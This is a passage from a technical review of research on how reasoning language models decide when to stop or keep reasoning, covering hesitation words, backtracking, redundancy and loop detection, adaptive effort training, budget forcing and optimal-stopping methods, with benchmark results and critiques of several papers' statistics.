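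*Oops, Wait* (2026) finds both uses in real traces. It locates the point where the probability of the answer jumps, and classes each "wait" before it as rethinking and each one after it as recall. This requires token probabilities, and the words alone are a poor substitute. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looked at the first three words of every sentence in traces from three models. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common markers both before and after the model had settled on its answer. (Whether such reversals match changes in the hidden states is a separate question.)

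*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that once a model has written down a possible answer, its later reflections mostly confirm it. Its stopping method therefore looks for answers in the text rather than signs of hesitation. A second trained component predicts from the question whether to stop at the first answer or allow more reflection.

The word "wait" may also affect a model's reasoning less than it seems to. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after correct steps in a trace. In an OLMo-3 model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, numerical values changed about as often after "Wait," as after "Next," (a difference of −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 2.0). Yet a language model judging the same text labelled it a revision 15.3 points more often after "Wait,". Reinforcement learning also weakened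 the link between "wait" and real revisions, so a rule based on the word may stop working after further training.

LYNX uses three hesitation words, but only to place its checkpoints. *TrigReason* (2026), which pairs a small model with a large one, uses a longer list to detect when the small model is hesitating. To build the list, the researchers had a larger model pick out hesitant steps in 960 traces, used software to count the most frequent phrases in those steps, and kept the phrases that consistently conveyed hesitation.

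### Bursts of backtracking

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, look at how reversals are spaced. They treat each line of a trace as one step. The model that wrote the trace, with its reasoning switched off, scores how strongly each line reconsiders or redoes earlier work. A line counts as a backtrack if its score reaches a threshold, such as 50 out of 100. If dᵢ is the position of the i-th backtrack in words, it joins the previous one in a burst when

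dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁ ≤ 500

Backtracks at 1,000, 1,300, 1,700 and 4,000 words would thus form one burst of three and leave one on its own.

The main data are 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems. At thresholds of 50 and 60, the AIME 2024 traces compare as follows:

| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,500 words | about 3,500 words |
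| Bursts of two or more backtracks, per trace | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Share of lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% |

Most correct traces contain an early backtrack, and it tends to come sooner than in wrong traces, so an early backtrack is not a sign of failure. Wrong traces differ in that they keep backtracking, even near the end.

Length accounts for much of the difference in bursts. The median wrong trace was 2.6 times as long as the median correct one, and wrong traces had about 3.3 times as many bursts. At a threshold of 20, the ratio of bursts falls to 2.5, about what length alone would produce. The comparison at the end of the trace avoids this problem by using a rate per line, but correct traces may end with the model writing up an answer it has already reached. The difference had the same direction in 11 other combinations of model and question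 set, though it was small for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, at 0.66 bursts against 0.89.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also built a filter that uses the backtracks so far to abandon traces that look likely to fail. At 2,000 words, the remaining AIME 2024 traces were 73.5% accurate, compared with 10.0% for a rule that keeps only traces finished by then. This comparison overstates the filter's advantage, because almost no trace finishes within 2,000 words. The 10.0% equals exactly 3 of 30 problems, which suggests that problems with no finished trace counted as wrong.

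Without a filter, accuracy was 73.2%. Abandoning 21.7% of the traces at 2,000 words raised it by only 0.3 points, so the abandoned traces were probably little worse than the rest. At 12,000 words the filter raised accuracy to 79.4%, but keeping only the traces that had finished by then gave 80.6%. A simpler filter that used only backtracks per 1,000 words did about as well at 2,000 and 12,000 words and better in between. Statistical tests in the paper found extra information in the bursts, but it made little practical difference.

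### Whether a change of plan helps

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which gives a very different count. It counts a shift in reasoning only when a trace contains both a verbal cue, such as "wait", and a material change of plan, in which the model rejects an earlier idea, switches method or resolves a contradiction. Software finds the cue, then GPT-4o judges whether the plan changed, and doubtful cases count as no shift. These labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

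The study trained three small models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces at successive stages of training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. Only 6.31% of all traces contained a shift:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
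|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

For the smallest model, the paper's headline comparison is 2.57% accuracy with a shift and 16.44% without. This comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of those shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

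In mathematics, traces with a shift were much less accurate in all three models, partly because shifts were more common on hard problems. After d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for the problem, the smallest model's gap shrank from 18 points to 8. The same adjustment reduced the apparent benefit on crosswords to about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect of shifts did not become reliably positive later in training. At least in mathematics, a shift is therefore a sign that the attempt is going badly, though the shift may not have caused the failure.

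Running each question again with a sentence telling the model to reconsider raised the smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 correct ones wrong. On crosswords, the gain was under half a point. Every cue tested was an instruction to reconsider, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the wording mattered. The comparison of "Wait," with "Next," is a reason to doubt that it did.

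These findings may not carry over to models that write long traces. The mathematics prompt capped responses at 750 tokens, while Qwen3-8B wrote thousands on AIME. Most of its correct traces there contained a backtrack. The paper also checked DeepSeek-R1 but gives conflicting figures for how often that model shifts, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

### Redundant steps and loops

PUMA, the method from *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, looks for steps that add nothing new. A small model, f, turns each step into a vector, and the redundancy of step rₜ is its greatest similarity to any of the k steps before it:

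sₜ = max cos(f(rⱼ), f(rₜ)), for j from t − k to t − 1

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. PUMA normally compares each step only with the one before it and flags a cosine above 0.35.

An ordinary similarity measure would not work well here, because two steps about the same triangle can look alike even when the second makes progress. It could also miss repetition in different words, as in line 4 of the train problem, which restates an earlier result. The researchers therefore trained the small model on labelled examples of progress and repetition.

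A flag alone does not stop the trace. PUMA takes trial answers at two flagged steps and stops only if they match, the first has confidence above 0.98, and confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03. The paper measured the value of each part by removing it from the method, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on five benchmarks:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | – |
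| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Without the redundancy detector | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Without the check that answers match | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Without the confidence check | 53.7% | 55.3% |

Redundancy helps in choosing when to test an answer, since checking after every step instead lowers accuracy by four points. Removing the confidence check lowers accuracy even more, so redundancy is not enough by itself. PUMA's accuracy gain over full reasoning comes from the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each. On the larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench sets, its accuracy fell by 0.4 and 2.0 points, respectively. Across five models, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens on average, with about the same accuracy.

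REFRAIN, a 2025 method, applies a similar idea to reflection. *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes it as detecting redundant reflection and stopping the trace using an adaptive threshold.

In extreme cases, a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. Their test, LoopBench, has 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62.0% of them, compared with 6.7% of AIME 2025 problems. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench tasks with its reasoning mode on. Statement loops are mainly a problem of reasoning models. Qwen3-8B produced them on 10.4% of tasks and its base model on 1.7%, while the two had similar rates of numerical loops, at 18.9% and 20.6%.

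The meaning of the text can start to repeat before its wording does. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their hidden states and showed a trace cycling through the same few groups while the sentences were still worded differently. A search for repeated phrases would detect this loop late. To predict loops earlier, Duan and colleagues monitor hidden states with a running total like the one used with J64. The words "But" and "Wait" also became unusually frequent just before a statement loop began.

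Once a loop starts, the entropy of the next token drops towards zero, because the model can predict the repeated text almost perfectly. A stopping method that averages token confidence over the trace could wrongly count this as certainty about the answer.

PUMA has a separate rule for long runs of redundant steps. After 50 steps, it can end such a run if the best trial answer so far had a confidence of at least 0.8. In three models, 53% to 68% of the traces that this rule stopped had wrong answers both with and without the early stop. The rule mostly saves tokens on failed attempts, and removing it in the test with a 7-billion-parameter model cut the token saving from 35.6% to 22.6%.

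### Errors on the page

Wrong traces tend to be longer, so they will contain more of almost any suspicious phrase. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Know When to Stop* by comparing traces of similar length. They divided 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME 2024 into five groups by word count, then searched each group for simple text patterns.

Recomputed numbers best distinguished wrong traces from correct ones. Wrong traces had between 1.5 and 3 times the rate of correct ones in every length group except the longest. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 recomputed numbers per 100 words and correct ones had 4.9, and in the next group the rates were 9.9 and 5.2. Phrases that mark a contradiction, such as "can't be right", were also more common in wrong traces, but the difference was smaller and the phrases appeared less than once per 2,000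 words. Hedging words such as "hmm" appeared about once per 200 words in both correct and wrong traces.

Hedging may be more informative on other tasks. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), models classified classroom talk, and words such as "might" and "I think" were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers.

The measure of recomputation is crude because it counts any number that appears at least three times near arithmetic symbols, even a 2 used in three unrelated equations. Grouping by length also doesn't hold the problem constant, and some problems involve far more arithmetic than others.

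Lee and colleagues then trained models to reflect more usefully. They started from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, so when a trace finds the right answer and later abandons it, training also penalises the steps that led to the right answer.

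Their method, DASH, divides the trace wherever an answer appears. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the trace contains the answers 10, 12, 12 and 15, in that order. DASH rewards the text that leads from 10 to 12, gives less credit to the text that confirms 12, and penalises the text that leads to 15, more heavily the longer it continues. It gives a weak reward to the text before the first answer because the trace reaches 12 at some point.

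Adding DASH to GRPO raised the Nemotron model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 57.0% to 57.5%. Adding it to Dr. GRPO, an improved version of GRPO, raised the average from 58.1% to 59.5%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Two other models gained 1.5 and 4.1 points over GRPO.

DASH produced traces of almost the same length as Dr. GRPO. Phrases for abandoning an approach were 41% less common with DASH, but phrases for acknowledging a contradiction were 13% more common. In one geometry problem, the model trained with DASH identified a distance as impossible, corrected its error about how two circles touched, and solved the problem. The model trained with GRPO alone tried one substitution after another until it ran out of tokens. Like "wait", a contradiction can mark either a failing attempt or the point where the model detects its mistake.

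Many wrong traces contain no visible error. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, used algebra software to check every equation in GSM8K solutions written by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023. In 67.1% of the wrong solutions, every equation was true. In one question, the owner of 16 eggs eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and 4, doubled the result and answered $82 instead of $18. All four calculations are correct, but the question gives no reason to multiply 16 by 3.

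A detector based on the text had an AUROC of 0.741, but it flagged only 12% of solutions that correctly carried out a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions.

Hegde also built a redundancy signal but dropped it because it did not separate right solutions from wrong ones. This is compatible with PUMA's results, because the two signals have different purposes. PUMA uses redundancy to judge whether the reasoning has stopped making progress, whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that worked out $82 three times would be both redundant and wrong, and stopping it after the first time would not change its answer. The traces also differ. GSM8K solutions are short and often need similar steps, such as working out the cost of apples and then of pears, which Hegde's signal wrongly counted as duplicates.

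To catch wrong plans, Hegde turned each solution into a small program, changed one number in the question, and checked whether the program's result matched the model's answer to the new question. When they matched, the original solution was correct 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% overall. A mismatch was weaker evidence, since it also occurred for 45.5% of correct solutions.

Finding wrong answers did not do much to fix them. The text-based detector flagged 540 of 1,319 test solutions, and 473 of those were indeed wrong. A second attempt corrected 58 of them but spoiled 50 of the 67 that had been right, for a net gain of 8. If R is the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs and D the share of right answers that it damages, retrying helps only when the proportion of flagged answers that are wrong exceeds

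D / (R + D)

Here R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%, so the detector had to be right 85.9% of the time to break even, and it was right 87.6%. A stronger model might repair more of its mistakes, which would lower this threshold.

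## Recognising when more reasoning is needed

A weak stopping signal is a reason not to answer yet, but further reasoning may not improve the answer. In the problem about Allen's age, the early trial answers kept changing because the calculation was unfinished, and continuing to reason led the model to the right answer.

In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 54 from 3, 7 and 25. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) gave these puzzles to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its correct solutions took about 300 tokens, and more tokens did not help on the puzzles it failed. Confidence could be equally low whether or not more tokens would help. To tell these cases apart, a system has to estimate how much the chance of a right answer would rise with more tokens, rather than the current chance of being right.

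### Choosing whether to reason at all

The earliest possible checkpoint comes before any reasoning. *The Zero-Step Thinking* tests early-exit signals at that point by giving the model a ready-made trace that contains only a stock sentence, such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking". Software then reads each signal once. A high score lets the model answer directly, and a low one makes it reason in full. The signal can reflect the question and the model's first guess, but no actual work. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the results were:

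| How the system decides | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens saved | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 93.0% | – | 47.5% | – |
| Never reason | 78.0% | 81.0% | 19.2% | 91.9% |
| Model states its confidence in words | 82.6% | 56.7% | 29.3% | 51.5% |
| Model judges whether it needs to reason | 90.0% | 17.5% | 38.9% | 18.0% |
| Agreement between trial answers | 89.2% | 27.0% | 31.3% | 43.4% |
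| Probe on hidden states | 92.2% | 3.7% | 47.0% | 3.0% |
| Confidence in a trial answer (DEER) | 93.2% | 4.6% | 47.0% | 2.1% |
| Entropy of a trial answer | 92.6% | 5.6% | 48.0% | 20.8% |

(The probe's saving on MATH-500 follows from the paper's token counts. The paper prints 27.5%, which does not match them.)

The last three signals kept accuracy almost unchanged, mostly because they rarely let the model skip its reasoning. DEER let it skip on 8.4% of MATH-500 questions and 4.0% of GPQA-Diamond questions. Entropy on GPQA-Diamond is the only case here with a sizeable saving and no loss of accuracy. The comparison also favours these three signals, because the researchers picked their thresholds by hand from results on the test questions, while the confidence and agreement methods had to use a fixed threshold.

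When the researchers varied the thresholds, every method beat a random choice with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but even the best method sometimes did worse than random with the 7-billion-parameter model. The probe was also poorly calibrated for the larger model, with scores off by 13 percentage points on MATH-500 and 53 on GPQA-Diamond.

A stock sentence did not reliably stop the 32-billion-parameter model from reasoning, so there was little real choice between direct and ordinary responses. On AIME 2025, its "direct" answers averaged 13,933 tokens, compared with 11,155 for ordinary responses. The researchers suggest that the model restarted its reasoning after the end-of-thinking token.

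### Predicting success at different budgets

*Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Brown, Muppidi and Shahout, 2026) presents a method that runs before the model starts reasoning. It estimates the model's chance of being right after 16 tokens, 32 tokens and so on up to 256. More tokens should help if the estimates rise, but if they stay near zero, the model is unlikely to answer correctly within 256 tokens.

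The training data came from 100 traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote for each GSM8K question, with an answer forced every 16 tokens. If 60 of the 100 answers at 128 tokens are right, the target value there is 0.6. A small network then learns to predict all 16 values from the model's hidden state for the question. Middle layers worked best, and predictions from layer 16 of 28 had a correlation of 0.74 with the true values on new questions. The correlation was 0.44 for a fine-tuned copy of the model that read the question text.

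A scheduler uses the curves to share a fixed number of tokens among a batch of questions. It gives each question 16 tokens, then gives each further block of 16 to the question with the largest predicted gain, p(b + 16) − p(b), where p(b) is the predicted chance of success with b tokens. If the next block would raise this chance from 0.30 to 0.55 on question A, from 0.70 to 0.75 on B and from 0.02 to 0.03 on C, the block goes to A. Question C comes last, even though the model is least likely to get it right. When Brown and colleagues ran the scheduler on the true curves, most tokens went to easy questions at small budgets, and hard questions got a large share only at the end.

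The scheduler considers only the next block, so it can give too few tokens to a question whose chance of success stays flat for 100 tokens and then jumps. Prediction errors also matter. Scheduling with the hidden-state predictor beat equal budgets when the average was below about 96 tokens per question, but did worse beyond 96 to 128. Sorting questions into easy, medium and hard worked better at every budget tested. The largest gain over equal budgets was 7.9 percentage points, which is surprisingly good given that the sorting was right for only 66.3% of questions, and calling every question medium would have been right for 58.7%.

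All of these budgets are tiny. *The Zero-Step Thinking* reports that the same model averaged 2,455 tokens on GSM8K when it reasoned in full, and got 85.7% right. Brown and colleagues class about a fifth of the questions as hard because the model rarely solves them within 256 tokens, and they describe some as hard or impossible. Since the model fails on only about a seventh when it can finish, at least some of the hard questions needed only more tokens. A prediction that the model will probably fail therefore holds only for the budgets it covers. Guan and colleagues found that, on longer traces, an adapted version of the method fell below the best achievable result for per-question caps.

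### Training a model to choose its effort

A model can also learn to make this choice itself. Kassenaar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to begin each response with one of three mode words: NoThink, Short or Long. They used GRPO with a reward that depends on the mode and on L, the number of tokens that follow:

- NoThink: 1.3 × 0.99984^L for a right answer
- Short: 1.2 × 0.99994^L for a right answer
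- Long: 1.0 for a right answer at any length

A wrong answer gets no reward. During training, an answer also counts as wrong if it comes after 1,024 tokens in NoThink or 3,000 in Short. A right answer of 256 tokens gets a reward of 1.25 in NoThink and 1.00 in Long, so at that length NoThink has the higher expected reward if its chance of success is more than 80% of Long's. This reward depends on what longer reasoning would add, which a confidence score does not measure.

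The choice has to make a difference, or the model cannot learn it. An earlier version with two modes, trained on Countdown, settled on a single mode within 30 to 50 training steps, because there were essentially no puzzles that long reasoning solved and short reasoning did not. On mathematics problems all three modes survived, with some help from a term in the training that discourages overuse of any one mode. The trained model compares with the original as follows:

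| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1,930 | 459 |
| MATH-500 | 79.6% | 78.2% | 4,743 | 2,810 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 24.8% | 24.9% | 12,266 | 10,716 |

Judging by response length, the model seems to have chosen Long for nearly all of the hard AIME problems. It used 13% fewer tokens on them, with no gain in accuracy. The paper says the trained model stays within one or two points of the original's accuracy, but it lost five points on GSM8K, so some of the questions it treated as easy were not easy.

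Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, adjust the reward to each question. A reference model first makes 16 attempts, which give a success rate and an average length, τ. A right answer reached with T tokens then earns a small bonus in proportion to

λ = exp(−αT / τ)

where α is about 0.9 times the success rate. A right answer without reasoning earns the full bonus. If the reference model solved a question 12 times out of 16, a right answer of average length keeps about 51% of the bonus. If it solved the question only twice, a right answer of average length keeps 89%. Long reasoning therefore costs less on harder questions.

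The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model reasoned on about a fifth of the easiest MATH-500 problems, over 70% of the hardest and every AIME problem. Shim and colleagues score AIME by the share of problems the model answers correctly at least once in three attempts. This share rose from 46.0% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 32.0% to 40.0% on AIME 2025. Average length on AIME 2024 fell by 27.9%, from 14,195 tokens to 10,236.

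Most of that gain probably comes from the additional training on mathematics. DeepScaleR-Preview, another model trained on the same problems but without the adaptive reward, scored 58.0% on AIME 2024 with only 8,473 tokens. The larger, 7-billion-parameter version of When2Think also improved on AIME 2024, from 60.0% to 68.7%, but its responses became 8% longer. Several methods that cut length more aggressively did worse on hard problems. One of them, LC-R1, cut the smaller model's responses on AIME 2024 to 7,972 tokens, but also lowered its score to 36.0%.

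Both methods give a wrong answer the same reward whether it took 500 tokens or 16,000, so neither trains a model to abandon a question it cannot solve. As a result, the lengths of wrong responses in When2Think range up to the token limit. Getting a model to give up early requires a separate stopping rule.

### Effort settings in released models

Users can also set how much a model reasons. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and according to *The Zero-Step Thinking* they skip it as described above, by starting from a trace that has already ended. Closed commercial models have offered finer control. In 2025, OpenAI's developer documentation listed low, medium and high effort for o3-mini, and Anthropic's described a maximum number of reasoning tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Flash described a token budget that developers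 could set or leave to the model. None of these documents described which signals determined when the models stopped reasoning.

One reasoning setting rarely suits every question, as Qwen3-8B's uneven scores without reasoning on OptimalThinkingBench showed. Asking for a certain length in the prompt does not reliably replace a built-in setting. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *s1* that their model could not reliably count its own tokens. When they specified a number of steps instead, the model wrote many short steps or a few long ones and used a similar number of tokens in total. A general instruction to think for a long time did increase the length.

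### Prolonging a trace with "Wait"

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced, can lengthen a trace as well as cut it short. When the model is about to write the end-of-thinking token, software blocks it and adds "Wait" instead. In one example, the model tried to finish too early, after counting only two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, checked the letters again and found three.

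On AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of their 32-billion-parameter model, s1-32B, from 50.0% to 56.7% (from 15 to 17 of 30 problems). The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end of the reasoning too often could send the model into loops. The wording made little difference. With two extensions, "Wait" solved one more AIME problem than "Hmm", and the two scored the same on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond. Extending the trace without adding any word lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 93.0% to 90.2%.

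Budget forcing extends every trace, whether or not it needs extending. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, shows what this leads to. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model first chose 9.11, switched to 9.8 after one "Wait" and returned to 9.11 after another. The published outputs of s1-32B show similar reversals, and its accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. Wu also tested four other models on AIME 2024, averaging over several runs:

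| Model | First answer | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

Only one of the four models writes long reasoning traces by default. It gained nothing, and almost all of its answers stayed the same. Wu added "Wait" after the complete response, not inside the reasoning trace, which may make real revision less likely. Even so, most extensions were wasted, and Wu concludes that adding "Wait" is not guaranteed to help without some way of knowing when to stop.

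### Promising lines that the model drops

A model can also write too much overall and still need to reason further about one approach. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang et al.) points out that frequent changes of approach have two possible causes. The model may have found a workable approach and failed to follow it through, or it may not understand the problem and try one hopeless idea after another. Staying with an approach would help only in the first case.

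Their underthinking score separates the two causes after the fact. For each wrong response, it is

1 − T̂ / T

where T is the length of the response and T̂ is the position at which the first workable line of reasoning ends. In the geometry problem described earlier, that line ended at token 411 out of 7,681, so the score is 0.946. If the response contains no workable line, T̂ equals T and the score is zero. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.37 on AIME 2024 and 0.65 on the hardest MATH500 problems, while the weaker QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 0.65 and 0.58, so greater ability did not consistently mean less underthinking.

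The study's best-known result is that more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one workable line of reasoning. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the language models that judged the lines also accepted about 18% of a sample of lines that had led to wrong answers. If a response contained six hopeless lines and the judges' errors were independent, they would accept at least one of the lines 70% of the time. Errors on the same problem are probably correlated, which would lower that rate, but many wrong responses contain far more than six lines.

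Later work supports the general pattern. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that on MATH-500, models abandon lines of reasoning too soon more often as problems get harder, and more often in wrong answers than in right ones. This does not show that switching causes the errors, since hard problems could cause both.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, test the abandoned lines more directly, by having the model finish them. Their method works in four steps:

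1. Software splits a trace wherever the model changes direction. It looks for phrases such as "alternatively", or for high entropy on both sides of a paragraph break.
2. The model receives the question and a single line of reasoning, and continues from there. Software blocks words such as "wait", "but" and "however" until the model gives an answer.
3. If the answer is right, the line counts as promising.
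4. Training then teaches the model to prefer the steady continuation to what it originally wrote after that line.

The entropy check finds changes that have no marker word. In one trace, the model got stuck on the angles in a regular polygon and switched to coordinates, writing "Let me think about the coordinates". Entropy rose sharply at that point.

Across four models, this training shortened responses by 19% to 35% on average and raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. Although the training used only mathematics, the models also wrote 16% to 24% less on programming tasks and gained 2.9 to 11.4 points. Peng and colleagues argue that blocking changes of approach everywhere, as earlier methods do, also prevents a model from leaving a line of reasoning that is wrong.

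A right answer in step 3 does not prove that the line was useful, since the model might have solved the problem from the question alone. The test also requires the correct answer, so it can label lines for training but cannot determine whether to continue the current line during a new trace.

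## Turning a signal into a decision to stop or continue

Most of the methods described so far stop once their signal passes a fixed threshold. Other rules compare the likely gain from further reasoning with the computation it requires, or set the threshold to keep a particular kind of error below a limit.

### Why a fixed threshold transfers poorly

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Thinking* that few signals are scaled so that a score of 0.9 always means a 90% chance of being right. Choosing a threshold is therefore not usually the same as choosing an error rate. When they compared several signals, the threshold that gave a particular error rate varied widely between them. A developer who replaces a token budget with a confidence threshold still has a number to tune, and the new number is harder to interpret.

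Thresholds also change meaning between models and tasks, as the earlier results for ThinkBrake and the probe trained on logic questions showed. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) chose its method's threshold separately for each benchmark, and the best values were 0.875 to 1.0 on MATH and 0.625 to 0.875 on GPQA.

Sometimes no threshold works well. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* tested confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On OlympiadBench, even the strict thresholds often stopped the reasoning too soon. On GPQA-Diamond, early stops became reliable only at thresholds that saved few tokens.

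*SABER* (2026), a method that stops when the reasoning looks stable, seems to be an exception. Its accuracy and token use changed little for thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95 when tested with three models on OlympiadBench. But this was the only benchmark in the test, so the best range could be different on other tasks.

### Comparing the value of stopping and continuing

Even a perfectly calibrated score for current correctness isn't enough to decide when to stop, because the decision also depends on how much further reasoning would help. Suppose two traces each have a 0.60 chance of giving the right answer now, and generating another 1,000 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than 0.05. If those tokens would raise the chance to 0.62 in the first trace and 0.90 in the second, the first should stop and the second should continue. No threshold on current correctness can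 separate the two, because both have the same score.

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues built OS-Pruner, released in July 2026, around this comparison. The reward for stopping is

r = A − λL

where A is the accuracy of the answer, L is the number of tokens written so far and λ is the price of a token. In the example, λ is 0.00005. Choosing when to stop so that the expected reward is as high as possible is called an optimal stopping problem.

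The value of a prefix s, ignoring the tokens already spent, satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max { A(s), E[V(s′) − λΔL] }

Here A(s) is the chance that an answer given now would be right, s′ is the prefix after one more step, ΔL is the number of tokens in that step, and E is the average over the steps the model might write. The value of a prefix is the larger of A(s) and the value of continuing, which is the average value of writing one more step and then choosing again, minus a penalty for that step. The best rule stops when A(s) is at least as large as the value of continuing.

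The paper proves that a fixed threshold can do arbitrarily worse than the best stopping rule. For any per-token penalty between 0 and 1 and any number K, there is a stopping problem in which the best rule's expected reward is more than K times that of the best threshold. This holds even if the threshold is applied to the exact probability that the current answer is right.

The proof uses two equally likely prefixes with the same signal value. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being right if the model stops there, a right answer scores 1, and each further token subtracts 0.1. The first prefix reaches an answer that is certain to be right after one more token, while the second runs for nine more tokens and ends up wrong. The best rule continues only the first, for an average score of 0.455. A threshold on the signal must either stop both, which averages 0.01, or continue both, which averages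 0.

The theorem does not establish how common such cases are. The loss is small in the earlier example, where continuing both traces yields 0.71 on average, compared with 0.725 for the best rule.

OS-Pruner learns when to stop without calculating V. As with the correctness probes, trial answers from finished traces supply the training data, here as the reward for stopping after each paragraph. A small network reads the hidden states and outputs πᵢ, the probability of stopping after paragraph i. Training then maximises the expected reward:

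R = Σ [(1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πᵢ₋₁)] πᵢ rᵢ

The product in square brackets is the chance that the trace has not stopped before paragraph i. When the penalty for continuing was low, training from scratch often produced a rule that almost never stopped the trace, so Ehab and colleagues start with a higher penalty and lower it in stages.

They report savings of roughly 20% to 60% on most combinations of model and benchmark, with less than two points of accuracy lost. The table compares OS-Pruner with a network of the same design that predicts correctness and stops at a fixed threshold:

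| Model and questions | Accuracy after full reasoning | OS-Pruner: accuracy, tokens saved | Correctness threshold: accuracy, tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.0%, 59.3% | 87.5%, 40.6% |
| Same model, MATH-500 | 77.4% | 78.1%, 60.8% | 76.9%, 33.5% |
| Same model, AIME | 48.0% | 47.1%, 6.9% | 47.9%, 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | 93.4% | 92.7%, 19.8% | 92.4%, 14.7% |
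| Same model, MATH-500 | 92.3% | 89.4%, 35.3% | 92.0%, 6.3% |
| Same model, AIME | 67.5% | 66.0%, 6.4% | 67.4%, 0.7% |

(For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the paper's text gives a saving of 52.8% and a gain of 2.7 points, which do not match its own table.)

Most of the saving comes from easier questions. With the smaller model, OS-Pruner clearly beats the threshold on GSM8K and MATH-500. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, it saves far more but loses 2.9 points. The comparison may somewhat favour OS-Pruner, because the threshold was never set below 0.7 and each method's setting was chosen for the best balance of accuracy and length in the results.

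*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov et al., 2026) retested OS-Pruner on Qwen3-1.7B. When accuracy was allowed to fall by one point, OS-Pruner saved 49.7% of tokens on new mathematics questions from the same sources as the training questions, compared with 21.0% for DEER and 21.9% for CoDE-Stop. These figures use the settings that worked best on the test questions, so a real system would probably save less.

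OS-Pruner has to train a new network for each token price. Ni and colleagues avoid this with BELT, since the price of a token doesn't affect which answers the model will give. BELT trains one probe to predict four outcomes:

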